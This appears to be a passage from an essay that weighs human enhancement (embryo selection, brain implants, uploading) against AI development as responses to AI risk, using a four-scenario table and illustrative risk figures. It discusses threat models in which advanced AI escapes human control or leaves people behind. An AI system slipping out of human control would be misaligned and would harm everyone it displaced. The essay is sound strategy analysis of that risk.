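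The AI waiting periods that Amodei has proposed would add up to a few months over several generations of models. If AI arrives as early as the shortest forecast, the enhancement plans would need a delay of decades, and the two genetic plans would need one that long under most of the other forecasts too. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They write that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development" and that the first step is to shut down the companies building frontier AI. Supporters of genetic enhancement sometimes reply that bringing it forward by ten years would still help if AI took 40 or 50 years to arrive. That is true, but most forecasters close to the field no longer expect AI to take that long.

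### Two restraints, four possible worlds

Humanity could forgo human enhancement, advanced AI, both or neither. The table gives each position's prediction and the worldwide agreement each outcome would need.

| | Advanced AI allowed | Advanced AI forgone |
|---|---|---|
| **Enhancement allowed** | *Merging:* people keep up with AI. *Enhancing people first:* AI arrives too soon, with disastrous results. *Neither helps:* the outcome depends on how AI is built. *Agreement needed:* none. | *Merging:* people have no superhuman AI to keep up with. *Enhancing people first:* researchers get the time they need. *Neither helps:* people are safe from AI while the ban lasts. *Agreement needed:* on AI. |
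| **Enhancement forgone** | *Merging:* AI leaves people behind. *Enhancing people first:* the same disaster. *Neither helps:* the outcome depends on how AI is built. *Agreement needed:* on enhancement. | *Merging:* people have no superhuman AI to keep up with. *Enhancing people first:* people are safe for now but have no way to end the ban safely. *Neither helps:* people are safe from AI while the ban lasts. *Agreement needed:* on both. |

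If AI development continues, only advocates of merging with AI predict that giving up enhancement would make people more likely to be displaced. Their position also has the weakest evidence, because no implant has yet made a healthy person more capable and a faster connection between brains and AI would not make AI obey. Yudkowsky and Soares expect continued AI development to end in disaster whether or not people are enhanced.

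A ban on enhancement would add more risk if governments also succeeded in holding AI back, because enhanced people would be more likely to be ready in time. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that enhanced people, if ready in time, would reduce the risk of losing control by 20 percentage points. If they have a 5% chance of being ready in time, forgoing enhancement adds one percentage point to the risk. If a 30-year pause in AI development raises that chance to 70%, forgoing enhancement adds 14 points.

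Enhancement could also affect how long an AI ban lasts. People might support the ban for longer if they expected a new, enhanced generation to make AI safe, as Benson-Tilsen suggests when he says that delay helps only if there is a way out. But some enhancement research could undermine the ban. He warns that even a partly successful attempt to copy a human brain into software, known as uploading, could be a major advance in AI. A government that wanted to hold back AI while enhancing people would therefore have reason to allow embryo selection but forbid uploading.

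The plan to enhance people first also needs the easier agreement. It requires worldwide restraint only on AI, which is easier to inspect than enhancement. Not every country has to allow enhancement, because a few thousand exceptional researchers could all come from one country. A world that forgoes enhancement but allows AI needs the harder agreement and would still have to deal with superhuman machines.
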